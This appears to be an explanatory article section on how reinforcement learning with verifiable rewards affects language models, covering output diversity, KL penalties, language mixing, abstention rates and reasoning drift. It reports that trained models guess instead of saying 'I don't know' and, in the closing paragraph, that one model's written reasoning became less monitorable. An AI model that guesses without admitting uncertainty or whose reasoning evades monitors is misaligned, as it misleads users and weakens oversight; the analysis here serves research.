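A model's outputs can become less varied even when it can still solve every question it could solve before. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps with DAPO and with GRPO, and three measures of output diversity fell steadily under both. The paper also counted three-token phrases that appeared in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Fragments of symbolic working became this common much faster than stock phrases or restatements of the question did, so the reasoning itself had become more uniform.

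Token-level entropy, which many training logs record, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It can stay high when a model varies its wording but reaches the same answers. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models had higher average token entropy than their starting models but gave a narrower range of final answers.

A model can also lose variety in its solution methods with little effect on the average KL per token. Suppose it starts with 100 equally likely ways to solve a problem and ends up using one. If nothing else changes, KL(π‖π₀) is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or 0.0009 nats per token over 5,000 tokens. That is about a ninetieth of the average Huan and colleagues measured on MATH-500, so even a complete loss of variety could easily go unnoticed in an average of that size.

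A KL penalty can slow the loss of diversity, but it can also limit improvement. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trains models to prove theorems, raising β to 0.1 stopped the decline in pass@k at large k, but the model then hardly improved on the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off in a simplified planning task. Diversity keeps declining without the penalty, while adding it preserves some of the base model's variety but limits how far training can raise the probability of valid steps to which the base model gave low probability. Other factors also matter, since AGPO kept a high pass@256 in mathematics at β = 0.

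### Changes in the reasoning text

Some changes are visible to anyone who reads the output. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which it trained with GRPO directly from a base model, mixed languages in its reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whichever language the reasoning is in, so it does not discourage mixing. A small KL penalty probably would not have prevented this, because a rare behaviour can become common with a KL divergence of only a few nats from the starting model.

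*Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips, began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text during training. Its developers tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped rising. Strictly limiting the size of each gradient worked better, and it stabilised the run without tying the model to its starting point.

Models also leave fewer questions unanswered after reinforcement learning. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can only help. Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning also has this effect. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for a version fine-tuned this way and 63 for one trained with reinforcement learning.

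In principle, a reward for correct answers doesn't limit how far the reasoning can move from human language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves this by constructing a series of models that mix the starting model with one that always gives the best answer after writing the reasoning text least likely in human language. As the second model's share grows, the reward doesn't fall, while the KL divergence from human language, KL(human‖π), grows without limit. The proof doesn't show that gradient training would find such models. The divergence also grows slowly. When the second model's share is 99.9%, KL(human‖π) is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats higher than it was for the starting model.

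In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that the written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Drift in a run without a KL penalty is one possible cause, but the public evidence can't establish it. Testing that explanation would require the run's β, a measure of how far Astra had moved from its own starting model, and ideally a matched run with a penalty. Comparing Astra with an earlier OpenAI model wouldn't be enough, because the two could also differ in pretraining, the length of reinforcement learning and what the rewards favoured. Any of these could make reasoning harder to follow, with or without a KL penalty.
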